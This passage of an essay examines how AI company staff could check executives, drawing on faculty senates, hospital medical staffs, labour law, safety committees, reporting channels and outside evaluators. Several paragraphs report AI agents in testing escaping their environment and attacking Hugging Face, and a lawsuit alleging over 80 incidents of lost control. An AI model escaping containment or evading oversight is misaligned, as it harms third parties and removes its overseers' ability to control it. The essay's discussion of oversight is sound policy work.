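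The regents approved the cuts 17 days later, eliminating all four programmes and merging four other departments into two schools, according to the University of Nebraska's *Regents approve program cuts to position NU for long-term sustainability* (2025). In early January Bennett announced that he would leave on the 12th, almost six months before his contract ended. *UNL Chancellor Bennett to resign Jan. 12* (Wendling, 2026) reports that he gave no reason and that the chair of the regents said the board had not discussed his contract as a group. AI researchers trying to stop a dangerous release would need to block the decision itself, because a new chief executive could not recall a model that other people had already copied.

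Nietzel and Ambrose think faculty should have voting seats on governing boards and a formal role in budgeting, so that fewer disputes lead to no-confidence votes. They also warn in *No-confidence votes in higher education are not just theatre* (2026) that even a justified vote can harden factions and prevent compromise.

### The Yeshiva ruling

Professors at Yeshiva University lost their right to a union because they had so much authority. In 1974 a faculty union asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) to let it bargain for the full-time professors. The union won the election, but the university refused to negotiate, arguing that the professors were managers. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980).

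Federal labour law excludes managerial employees because the employer is entitled to their undivided loyalty. The NLRB argued that this reason did not apply to professors, because universities expect them to use independent professional judgement. The Court replied that the professors' judgement determined the university's policy. They decided what to teach, how and to whom, much as a factory's managers would choose its product and customers. The test was effective control, so it did not matter that the professors decided as a group or that the trustees could overrule them.

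The ruling does not make every senior AI researcher a manager. The Court noted that engineers who led project teams had still counted as employees, despite considerable power to direct and evaluate their colleagues. It added that professors are not managers merely because they supervise their own research. NLRB v. Kentucky River (2001) later made it easier to classify professionals as supervisors when they direct others, and the law also excludes supervisors.

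Researchers could lose their legal protection as strikers if they gain collective power over the company's decisions. Suppose all the senior researchers at an AI company vote on whether each model is ready for release, and the chief executive nearly always follows the result. The company could argue that the researchers control its product as Yeshiva's professors did, and so are not protected. If the company had an elected council of 12 instead, only those 12 might lose protection, although no court has ruled on such a body. Employee ownership carries a similar risk. The Court cited earlier NLRB cases in which workers could count as managers because together they owned enough stock to have a substantial voice in the business.

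Since a 2014 case about Pacific Lutheran University, the NLRB has required universities that classify professors as managers, who have no legal right to bargain, to show that the professors actually control decisions or make recommendations that administrators routinely follow. An AI company that sets up a research council and ignores it would therefore have a weaker argument that its researchers are managers. But professors can end up with neither bargaining rights nor real influence over decisions. According to the AAUP's *How Managerial Are Faculty*, the Yeshiva ruling seriously hampered bargaining at private colleges, while administrators increasingly made academic decisions without faculty approval. Researchers who accept a council in place of a union could also end up without either if management later weakens the council.

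### How states have weakened faculty senates

Federal labour law does not cover state universities, so the Yeshiva ruling does not apply to them, but their faculties depend on state politicians for their authority. In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 37, which allows only a university's governing board to create a faculty senate. A senate may only advise. The president appoints its officers and one member from each college, and can remove members on the provost's recommendation. When a senate considers a vote of no confidence, it must record who attended. The law also forbids the use of shared governance to "obstruct, delay, or undermine" reforms the institution needs, so a senate that delayed a bad decision could be accused of breaking the law.

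The University of Texas regents went further and replaced faculty senates with advisory groups. The Austin campus has a 12-member board and a 60-member cohort, according to The Daily Texan's *University announces new structure for faculty advisory to comply with state law* (2025). Faculty kept a formal role in reviewing proposed programme cuts until May 2026, when the regents gave campus presidents more control. Professors can no longer appeal a president's decision to eliminate a whole programme and the jobs in it, as Texas Public Radio's *Mock funeral mourns death of academic freedom before UT System updates rule* (2026) reports.

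Alabama passed a similar law in April 2026. It exempted Auburn University, but Auburn's trustees still dissolved the senate in June. Faculty leaders heard of the plan a day before the board approved it unanimously and without public discussion, according to Truthout's *State Lawmakers Are Increasingly Meddling in the Affairs of Public Universities*. Most of the faculty were away for the summer. In *Auburn Faculty Protest Board's Curricular Overhaul* (Whitford, 2026), several professors said colleagues were afraid to object publicly. One traced the fear to Auburn's firing of several employees over social media posts the previous autumn. In September more than 160 professors and supporters protested outside a board meeting.

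Supporters of these laws reply that nobody elected the professors. *Model Legislation to Reform Faculty Accountability in Higher Education* (Sailer and Fortgang, 2026) accepts that faculties know a lot about education but says the public has not entrusted them with aligning universities with the public's interests. It calls for boards to correct institutions that have become insular. This is a serious objection to giving any profession final authority. But the public did not choose the chief executives of AI companies either, so the objection supports outside regulation of those companies more than it supports leaving the executives in charge.

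### Hospital medical staffs

Hospital doctors have more outside support than university faculties. To receive money from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, a hospital must meet federal conditions of participation. One requires an organised medical staff that is responsible for the quality of care and works under bylaws. The medical staff adopts the bylaws, and the hospital's board approves them. The staff also examines the credentials of doctors who want to practise at the hospital and recommends whom to appoint, but the board makes the appointments. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare, so a board that abolished its medical staff would put the hospital at risk.

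The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits most American hospitals, also bars both the medical staff and the board from amending the staff's bylaws alone. A companion standard, MS.01.01.01, as revised in 2011, lists what the bylaws must cover, including how doctors gain and lose the right to perform particular procedures. The medical staff itself must vote on the bylaws and can send proposals directly to the board, even if its own executive committee disagrees. Changes take effect only when the board approves them. A faculty senate under the Texas law has no comparable protection against changes made by one side.

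In 2012 the board of Avera Marshall, a hospital in south-western Minnesota, repealed the medical staff's bylaws and imposed new ones over the doctors' objections. The medical staff and two of its leaders sued. The lower courts held that the staff could not sue as an organisation and that the bylaws were not a contract. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed both rulings in December 2014 and sent the case back to the lower court to decide whether the hospital had broken the contract. An AI company's research staff could also argue that bylaws are a contract if their employment terms incorporated them. But other states' courts don't have to follow Minnesota's, and some have held that medical staff bylaws are not contracts.

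A similar dispute arose in Tulare, California, even though state law has since 2004 recognised a medical staff's right to choose its officers, hire its own lawyer and propose bylaws that the board may not unreasonably reject. In January 2016 the board of Tulare's public hospital dissolved the medical staff organisation and installed another, with new officers and bylaws. The ousted staff sued with the support of the California Medical Association. The hospital filed for bankruptcy in 2017 and closed for about a year, and a new board later settled with the doctors. Their legal right survived, but they needed years to challenge what the board had done in one evening. A court case of that length would be little use in stopping an AI company from releasing a model.

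### Where peer review failed

The medical staff's main tool is peer review, in which doctors examine a colleague's cases and can recommend retraining, supervision or loss of privileges. The doctor under review can usually ask for a hearing. A 1986 federal law shields reviewers from most damages claims if they act fairly and reasonably believe they are improving care. It also requires hospitals to report any restriction lasting more than 30 days to a national database, which other hospitals must check before they admit a doctor to their staff.

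Doctors can use peer review against competitors. In Astoria, Oregon, the surgeon Timothy Patrick turned down a partnership at the local clinic and opened his own practice. Doctors from the clinic then helped lead peer review proceedings against him at the town's only hospital. A jury awarded him $650,000 on his antitrust claims, and the trial judge tripled the award. In Patrick v. Burget (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the reviewers were not exempt from antitrust law.

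Reviewers can also be too lenient. In *Hospitals Drop the Ball on Physician Oversight* (2009), the consumer group Public Citizen found that almost half of American hospitals had not reported a single doctor to the National Practitioner Data Bank in its first 17 years. Small hospitals might have had little to report, but some hospitals kept suspensions to 30 days or less, which meant they did not have to report them. In 2002, federal agents raided the heart department at Redding Medical Center in California over allegations of unnecessary operations. Colleagues had raised doubts about the department for years, but it was very profitable and peer review had not stopped the operations. The hospital's owner paid the government $54 million without admitting wrongdoing.

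Researchers at an AI company would face both temptations. They might fail a rival team's model to get that team's computing power, or pass a friend's model because the value of everyone's shares depended on the launch.

### What AI researchers would need

Doctors and professors have several kinds of outside support that AI researchers mostly lack:

| Support | Hospital doctors | University professors | AI researchers |
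|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to practise | Required, from a state board | None, but often tenure | None |
| Accreditation | Requires an organised medical staff | Often requires a faculty role in the curriculum | None that requires a research staff body |
| Duty to outsiders | To patients, enforceable in court | To scholarship, mostly by custom | Voluntary codes of ethics |
| Outside enforcement | Medicare, state boards and courts | Accreditors and AAUP censure | No equivalent |

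The existing supports for professional self-government can weaken. The Alabama Legislature's *HB580* bars accreditors from taking certain actions related to state law, which could make it harder for them to defend a faculty's role. Hospitals and other companies now employ most American doctors. Many of these doctors would once have had their own practices and less to fear from a hospital's management.

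A licence would make the biggest difference in the hypothetical case, where two engineers refused the order and the chief executive could replace them with a third. If all three needed a licence, and the licensing board treated a hidden instruction of this kind as misconduct, the replacement would risk their career by agreeing. Medicine works in roughly this way, because if one doctor refuses to falsify a patient's record, the next has the same duty to refuse.

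There is little demand for such a licence. American engineering boards introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, tells members in its code of ethics to avoid harm, and it can expel those who break the code. But nobody needs to be a member to work at an AI company. A licence would also let established researchers keep newcomers out, a common complaint about licensing in other professions.

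A professional body inside an AI company could start without licences if the company gave it elected officers, its own budget and lawyer, and bylaws that neither side could change alone. It would need a defined area of responsibility, such as judging whether safety tests are adequate, and the board would have to explain any disagreement in writing. The company could still abolish the body unless somebody outside had a reason to object. Governments could provide outside pressure, as Medicare does for hospitals, by buying models only from companies with such a body, although a company that sold mostly to private customers might choose to forgo government sales.

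A professional body at an AI company would also have to review more than its own members' work. A hospital's medical staff judges doctors and has no general power to investigate the chief executive. An AI company could require a second researcher, chosen by the professional body, to approve every change to an internal model's standing instructions. To make an improper change, the chief executive would then have to deceive or recruit someone management had not picked, or find engineers willing to bypass the approval system.

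## Safety councils, ombudspersons and reporting channels run by the company

AI companies have people who review dangerous models and hear complaints from staff, but management or the board chooses them. Companies have sensible reasons to prefer appointees to an elected body. A safety committee can meet within hours, whereas the unions at Google DeepMind took six months to go from their first letter to a legal application. The committee can include people who understand the models, and staff can usually show them a trade secret without breaching a confidentiality agreement. An engineer can also mention a doubtful test result early, without accusing anyone or starting a labour dispute.

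These offices find it harder to handle complaints about the people who appointed them. How well they do so depends largely on who can dismiss their members and how they get their information.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Sam Altman sat on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee until September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and gave it the power to delay launches, according to Fortune (2024). The remaining members were Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs it; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

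A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General's office (2025) allows this Foundation committee to halt a release even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same regular information as the directors. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but does not need his consent.

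The memorandum has no rules on how members gain or lose their seats, and staff have no seat. Under ordinary Delaware practice, the Foundation's board would choose the members from among its own directors, and Altman rejoined that board in March 2024.

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He is a non-voting observer on the board of the business, according to the OpenAI Foundation, so he can hear its discussions without sharing responsibility for its profits. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

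Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony but doubts that the committee has the resources it needs. Its members work part-time, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff.

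In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee before the attack. The attack happened during testing, so a veto over releases would not have helped. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but its members could use that authority only if they knew about the problem.

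California sued OpenAI and the Foundation over the attack on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

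Much of the committee's information comes from people who work under the chief executive. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how OpenAI handled warnings at the time. A technical team tested models for dangerous abilities and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send the case to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. If the group decided that a risk was not serious, it could recommend doing nothing. The directors could overrule the chief executive, but they relied on his appointees to tell them when they should do so.

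### Anthropic's reporting channels and Google DeepMind's councils

Anthropic's procedures centre on its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage catastrophic risks. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Anthropic describes three main ways for staff to raise a safety concern: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggestions, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of the policy.

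AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, examined an earlier version of the rules for the anonymous channel. Under those rules, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, if they concerned him. Both are among the seven founders who control the special Class F share, and she is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who wanted to report him could reasonably hesitate, even if Kaplan and the president are scrupulous. In February 2026, according to its log of changes, Anthropic updated the rules to add more channels and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should be easier than making an accusation.

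The channel covers breaches of a policy that Anthropic itself writes. The first version committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026, and later clarified that it remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Staff can use the channel to report a broken commitment, but Anthropic does not breach the policy if it decides against a pause that the policy does not require.

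Google DeepMind has two internal councils. It has said that its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research, projects and partnerships, and that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the head of responsibility, chair it. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches certain dangerous capabilities needs approval from one of these councils or another corporate body before general release.

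None of the three companies has published full rules on appointments and dismissals, but the usual position is:

| Body | Who appoints and can dismiss | What it can block | Seat for ordinary staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Model releases | No |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's leaders | Nothing merely by receiving a report, though earlier policies gave him a joint decision with the chief executive on safeguards | No |
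| Google DeepMind's councils | Google DeepMind's leaders | General release of some high-risk models | None announced |

The engineers in the hypothetical case would struggle to use any of these bodies, because a hidden instruction to an internal model is not a release and might not breach a policy about catastrophic risk. OpenAI's committee would probably be their best option if they could reach Kolter directly, since it is the only one of the three outside the chief executive's chain of command.

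### What an ombudsperson can and cannot do

An ombudsperson would be easier to approach. The International Ombuds Association, the main professional body, expects its members to be independent, impartial, informal and confidential. An engineer could describe the order in private, and the ombudsperson would explain the options, such as a formal report. With permission, the ombudsperson could also take the concern to a director without naming the engineer. The association's standards allow an ombudsperson to break confidentiality if there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

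Ombudspersons do not conduct formal investigations, make binding decisions or overrule managers. Under the profession's standards, telling an ombudsperson about a problem does not count as notifying the company, so it does not oblige management to respond. These limits make it safer for employees to talk, but the employee or management still has to decide whether to act.

Confidentiality has limits too. In Carman v. McDonnell Douglas (1997), a former employee of the aircraft maker sued over his dismissal and asked for documents from its ombudsperson's office. A federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege that would protect them. Even without a name, the chief executive could work out who had complained if only two engineers had received the order. An ombudsperson could help more if employees in several departments separately noticed strange advice from the model, because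 no complaint would seem important on its own.

### The nuclear regulator's dissent process

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can file a differing professional opinion to challenge an established position on a technical, legal or policy matter. The agency must then answer in writing.

The employee normally tries to settle the matter with a supervisor first, then files a written statement. If the agency accepts the case, a senior manager appoints a panel, usually of three members, one of them from a list the employee suggests. The panel studies the evidence and reports to the manager, who decides. The agency aims to finish within 120 days. An employee who disagrees has a few weeks to appeal, usually to the agency's top career official, the executive director for operations. The employee can also ask the agency to publish the case file.

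Employees file only a handful of these opinions in a typical year. The best-known came from Michael Peck, once the senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In July 2013 he argued that the plant should shut down until its owner could show that the reactors met the earthquake requirements of their licence. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014 and his appeal that September, and the reactors kept running throughout. John Ma, an engineer, questioned the agency's review of a new reactor design, and on appeal in 2021 the executive director accepted part of his complaint.

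The NRC's process is slow and managers keep the final decision, so it would be a poor way to stop an AI release planned for next week. But it guarantees dissenters a reasoned answer from people they helped choose, which none of the AI companies publicly promises. The NRC also has a faster procedure that lets employees attach an objection to a document before managers approve it. An AI company could do the same with the document that authorises a release, so that nobody could sign it without seeing the objection.

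### The channel that California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

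An employee can use the channel to report, in good faith, a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it takes. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it doesn't have to share them with an officer or director the report accuses. This exception lets the company tell other directors about a complaint against the chief executive without warning him.

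The company has to open the channel only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk, broadly, is one that could lead to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain types, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

The two engineers might not qualify, and an instruction that biased hiring advice would probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. They could have a better case if the company had published false statements about how it managed such risks, because the act restricts those statements. Even then, the quarterly deadline could leave most directors uninformed for three months. The law entitles staff to report and to hear what happens next, but they can't use it to stop the activity while the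 company investigates.

### Ethics boards that failed

Companies have often given ethics boards impressive members and very little control. When DeepMind agreed to join Google in 2014, its founders insisted on an ethics board to oversee any AI with general human-level abilities. Its members included Larry Page and the philosopher Toby Ord. Lovely reports that the board met in 2015 and never again, and the founders apparently had no reliable way to make it meet. In 2017 they tried to break away from Google, but stayed after it raised their pay and that of their staff.

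Google tried again on 26 March 2019 with an eight-person outside council, which was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting. Informal staff pressure had more effect on Google here than the formal council did, but the staff used it to remove a check they distrusted.

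Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had a more active ethics board. In 2022, after studying a proposal to arm drones with Tasers, its members voted eight to four against even a limited trial. Axon did not have to follow this advice, and a few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, its chief executive announced plans to put such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned that June, and Axon paused the project. The public resignations may have contributed to the pause, but they also removed most of Axon's critics from the board.

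### Protection against dismissal

Caputo proposes giving safety staff inside AI companies some of the protections that American law has given to independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Presidents cannot easily replace the Fed's governors, who serve staggered 14-year terms and can be dismissed only for cause, such as misconduct. The Fed also funds itself with interest on government securities, so Congress cannot punish it by cutting its budget.

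At OpenAI, this would mean that the board had to approve appointments to the Safety Advisory Group and that nobody could dismiss members without cause. A separate fund, independent of the company's growth, would pay for their work. A member who recommended delaying a profitable model would then have less reason to fear losing the job.

If protection from dismissal were only a term in an employment contract, the company could probably dismiss the member anyway and pay damages, since American courts rarely order an employer to keep someone. Management could also abolish the group or stop sending it information without dismissing anyone, unless the certificate of incorporation guaranteed the group's existence, budget and access to documents.

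Caputo accepts that independent safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could go to beneficial products, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary. OpenAI has separately promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the pilot looks much more restrictive than Altman's original offer, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Caputo's safety officials would be harder for a chief executive to dismiss, but they would not represent the staff. A company could change that by letting employees elect some of the officials, but this raises a legal problem in the United States.

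### When a staff committee breaks the law

Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate or financially support a labour organisation, and so outlaws many works councils. A labour organisation includes any committee in which employees take part, if one of its purposes is "dealing with" the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions.

The leading case is Electromation (1992), which involved a non-union maker of electrical parts in Elkhart, Indiana. In 1989, after employees complained about changes to their pay and attendance rules, the company set up five committees on subjects such as absenteeism, smoking and pay. Managers chose the subjects and sat on the committees with employees. The NLRB ruled that the committees were labour organisations under the company's control, whether or not the company meant to keep a union out, and ordered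 it to disband them.

A council that only discussed whether a model was safe for the public would probably be lawful, because public safety is not a working condition. Staff would weaken this defence if they argued that safety should count as a working condition, as Scott Alexander suggests. A demand for more safety researchers would then concern working conditions even if staff made it through a council that the company created. In 1993, the NLRB ordered the chemical company DuPont to disband workplace safety committees that the company dominated.

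Giving the council real authority can solve the problem. "Dealing with" an employer generally means making proposals that management accepts or rejects, so a committee that makes the decisions itself may fall outside the definition. The NLRB reached that conclusion in Crown Cork & Seal (2001), about employee committees with substantial power at a Texas can factory. An AI company could therefore face less legal risk if it let an elected council halt releases than if it asked the council for advice on staffing. However, council members with that authority could lose their right to unionise, as the Yeshiva professors did.

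In an open letter to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice calls for "ethical AI working groups of non-managers" across the company. The groups would have "significant ownership" over their departments' goals and whether to use AI there, over whether and how to carry out AI-related layoffs or hiring freezes, and over how to reduce side effects such as environmental damage. The letter has 1,235 signatures from Amazon employees and 4,034 from people outside the company. Amazon has not publicly agreed to the demand.

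Layoffs are a working condition, so if Amazon set up the groups and only invited their suggestions, it could face the same objection as Electromation. It would have a better defence if the groups could make the decisions themselves. The law allows employee committees that the employer doesn't control, so employees could also form the groups on their own, choosing the members and agenda and taking no money from Amazon. The groups would still have no say over Amazon's sales to armies and police forces. The letter separately demands that management end AI work for violence, surveillance and mass deportation.

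## The case against giving staff formal power

Critics of formal staff power think a company's leaders should make the final decisions and outsiders should check them. Their economic arguments come from older work on worker-owned companies and codetermination. Their political arguments overlap with what AI executives now write about public oversight, although those executives mostly argue for outside evaluators, not against unions.

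### The cost of disagreement

In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), Henry Hansmann asked why investors, rather than employees, customers or suppliers, own most large companies. He defined owners, SciPod explains, as people who have both ultimate control of a company and a right to its residual earnings, or what remains after it has paid everyone else. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (Hansmann 2006) divides the costs of ownership into those of bearing risk, controlling managers and making decisions collectively.

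Investors can make collective decisions fairly easily because nearly all of them want a higher return, while employees often want different things. The economics blog antidismal (2018) quotes a 1988 article in which Hansmann suggested that employees' differing interests might be among the best explanations for why worker-owned companies, which otherwise have "some significant efficiency advantages", are rare. The blog adds that codetermination deliberately makes the interests of those in control more varied.

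Suppose an AI company lets its staff decide by majority vote what to do with a new model. It has 300 safety researchers, 400 product engineers and 300 sales staff, who rank three options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 safety researchers | Delay | Restricted release | Full release |
| 400 product engineers | Full release | Delay | Restricted release |
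| 300 sales staff | Restricted release | Full release | Delay |

The engineers dislike a restricted release because they would have to maintain two versions, and the sales staff want something to sell now. A full release beats a delay by 700 votes to 300, a delay beats a restricted release by 700 to 300, and a restricted release beats a full release by 600 to 400. Every option loses to another, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Management could get a full release by having staff vote first between a delay and a restricted release, then putting the winner, a delay, against a full release.

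The example is a good argument against running a company by staff vote, but a council with only a veto would accept or reject management's plan without having to choose among several alternatives. The safety researchers might still be disappointed, because their colleagues would approve a full release by 700 to 300 if the only alternative was a delay. Unless the researchers had their own veto, an outside regulator might serve them better than a staff majority.

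*When Should Control Be Shared?* accepts that differing interests lead to deadlock, but disputes Hansmann's claim that this explains why a single group usually owns a company. OpenAI and Anthropic have already divided control between groups with different aims, so they evidently think dividing control is worth some disagreement.

### Jensen and Meckling on codetermination

Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, attacked codetermination more directly. They argued that companies would adopt it by choice if both owners and workers gained from it, so the need for a law to impose it was strong evidence that it harmed owners. They expected workers to use their power to take money out of companies, and investors to respond by investing less.

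Opponents argue in part that staff may reject profitable investments if much of the return comes after they leave. Suppose a new data centre costs $100 million and earns $30 million a year for six years, or $180 million in total. Employees who share in profits only while they work at the company, and who expect to leave after three years, would count only $90 million of those earnings and vote against building it.

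The argument that staff would invest too little probably applies best to sales staff on commission, since they benefit most from deals that close this year. Product engineers at AI companies usually own stock, whose price reflects profits expected long after they leave, so they have more reason to support long-term investment. Safety researchers own stock too, but much of the benefit of their work goes to people outside the company. Stock ownership therefore weakens the argument, but it also gives staff the same reason investors have to want a risky release.

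Contrary to the prediction about investment, later research found no fall in Germany. The argument about voluntary adoption is harder to dismiss at AI companies, because scarce researchers could demand a formal say as a condition of joining. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks recruits to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually then become much more interested in the practice. The same pressure might lead companies to create an elected staff council if researchers cared enough about having one.

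But voluntary bargains work best when the people making them bear the consequences. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the damage would fall on strangers, who are not party to the company's employment contracts. For the same reason, if companies don't voluntarily limit pollution, that does not show that limits are a bad idea. This reply supports outside regulation at least as much as staff power, because employees would not bear most of the damage either.

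### Who gave researchers the authority?

One objection to a staff veto is that it moves power from one small private group to a slightly larger one. If the proposed Google DeepMind bargaining unit of 1,200 people had a binding vote on Google's Pentagon contract, 601 employees in London could cancel something that an elected American government had chosen to buy, and voters would have no say over those employees. AI company staff are also unusually rich and educated, so there is little reason to expect them to share the public's views on war, surveillance or how much risk to accept for a new medicine.

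Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, argued in The Washington Post in 2019 that technology executives should not make public policy. The same argument applies to their engineers. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and a staff election would not give society that say.

The objection is strong against letting staff direct a company, but weaker against letting them block some of its decisions. If both the chief executive and an elected council must approve a secret use of a model, the council can stop the chief executive but gains no power to use the model for its own purposes. Staff could still do harm with a veto, by blocking a safety measure that reduced the value of their shares or resisting a lawful order to withdraw a model. A well-drafted veto would have to exclude both.

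### Speed, secrecy and competition

A company whose AI agents have broken into somebody else's computers may need to change or shut down its systems within minutes, which is too soon for a staff ballot or a German conciliation committee. Supporters of staff power can answer that leaders should always be free to stop something at once, and that staff should have a veto only over starting or expanding it. Even with that limit, a council could delay an urgent release, such as a model that finds security flaws before attackers do.

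Government action, the critics' preferred alternative, can also be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Unlike the critics, Wiblin concludes that staff need to be able to object from inside, since there often won't be time to wait for governments.

Giving staff formal power also makes secrets harder to protect. Every representative who learns about an unreleased model is another person who could leak it or be approached by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to protect their models against threats from inside the company as well as outside. Military contracts are harder still. The United States generally grants security clearances only to citizens, and many AI researchers are foreign,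 so a staff representative might have to vote on a contract without being cleared to read it.

The need for secrecy is a good reason to keep the number of representatives small, and perhaps to require clearances for some of them. But the engineers who carry out a secret order already know about it, so secrecy is a poor reason to tell nobody else. Letting those engineers consult one trusted representative is much less objectionable than informing the whole staff.

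One argument against a staff veto is that it slows only the companies that have one. If staff at a careful company delayed its models for six months, customers and researchers might move to a less careful rival, giving that rival more influence over how the technology develops. In his second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Companies also face commercial pressure. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that each new capability can help a company justify its next funding round or stock-market listing.

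One objection is that a company held back by its staff would fall behind its rivals. Scott Alexander's answer, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, is for staff at rival companies to hold back together, though this could raise antitrust problems. The strength of the objection also depends on what the staff can veto. A company could lose its lead if staff delayed a release by six months, but a ban on secretly biasing an internal model towards the chief executive would hardly set it back, since the bias does not make the model any better.

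### What critics would have instead

The Decoder reports that Amodei wants qualified outsiders to test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency, modelled on the US agency that certifies aircraft, could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Unlike a staff council, it would answer to elected politicians and could apply the same rules to every company. This would meet the objections about legitimacy and competition.

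The details could make such a power very hard to use. Wiblin describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the risk was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it. A government that first learned of a danger from a newspaper would struggle to gather that evidence in time.

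Auditors could help by collecting evidence earlier. Until recently, they often tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. For instance, the Hugging Face attack came from models in testing. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outside evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

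On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. He proposed that they check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that Anthropic's safety reports have a basic limit: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to use external auditors or evaluators.

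### The evaluators so far

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture to do the evaluation, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they evaluate.

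The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI systems can do, is a more independent choice. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

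OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions.

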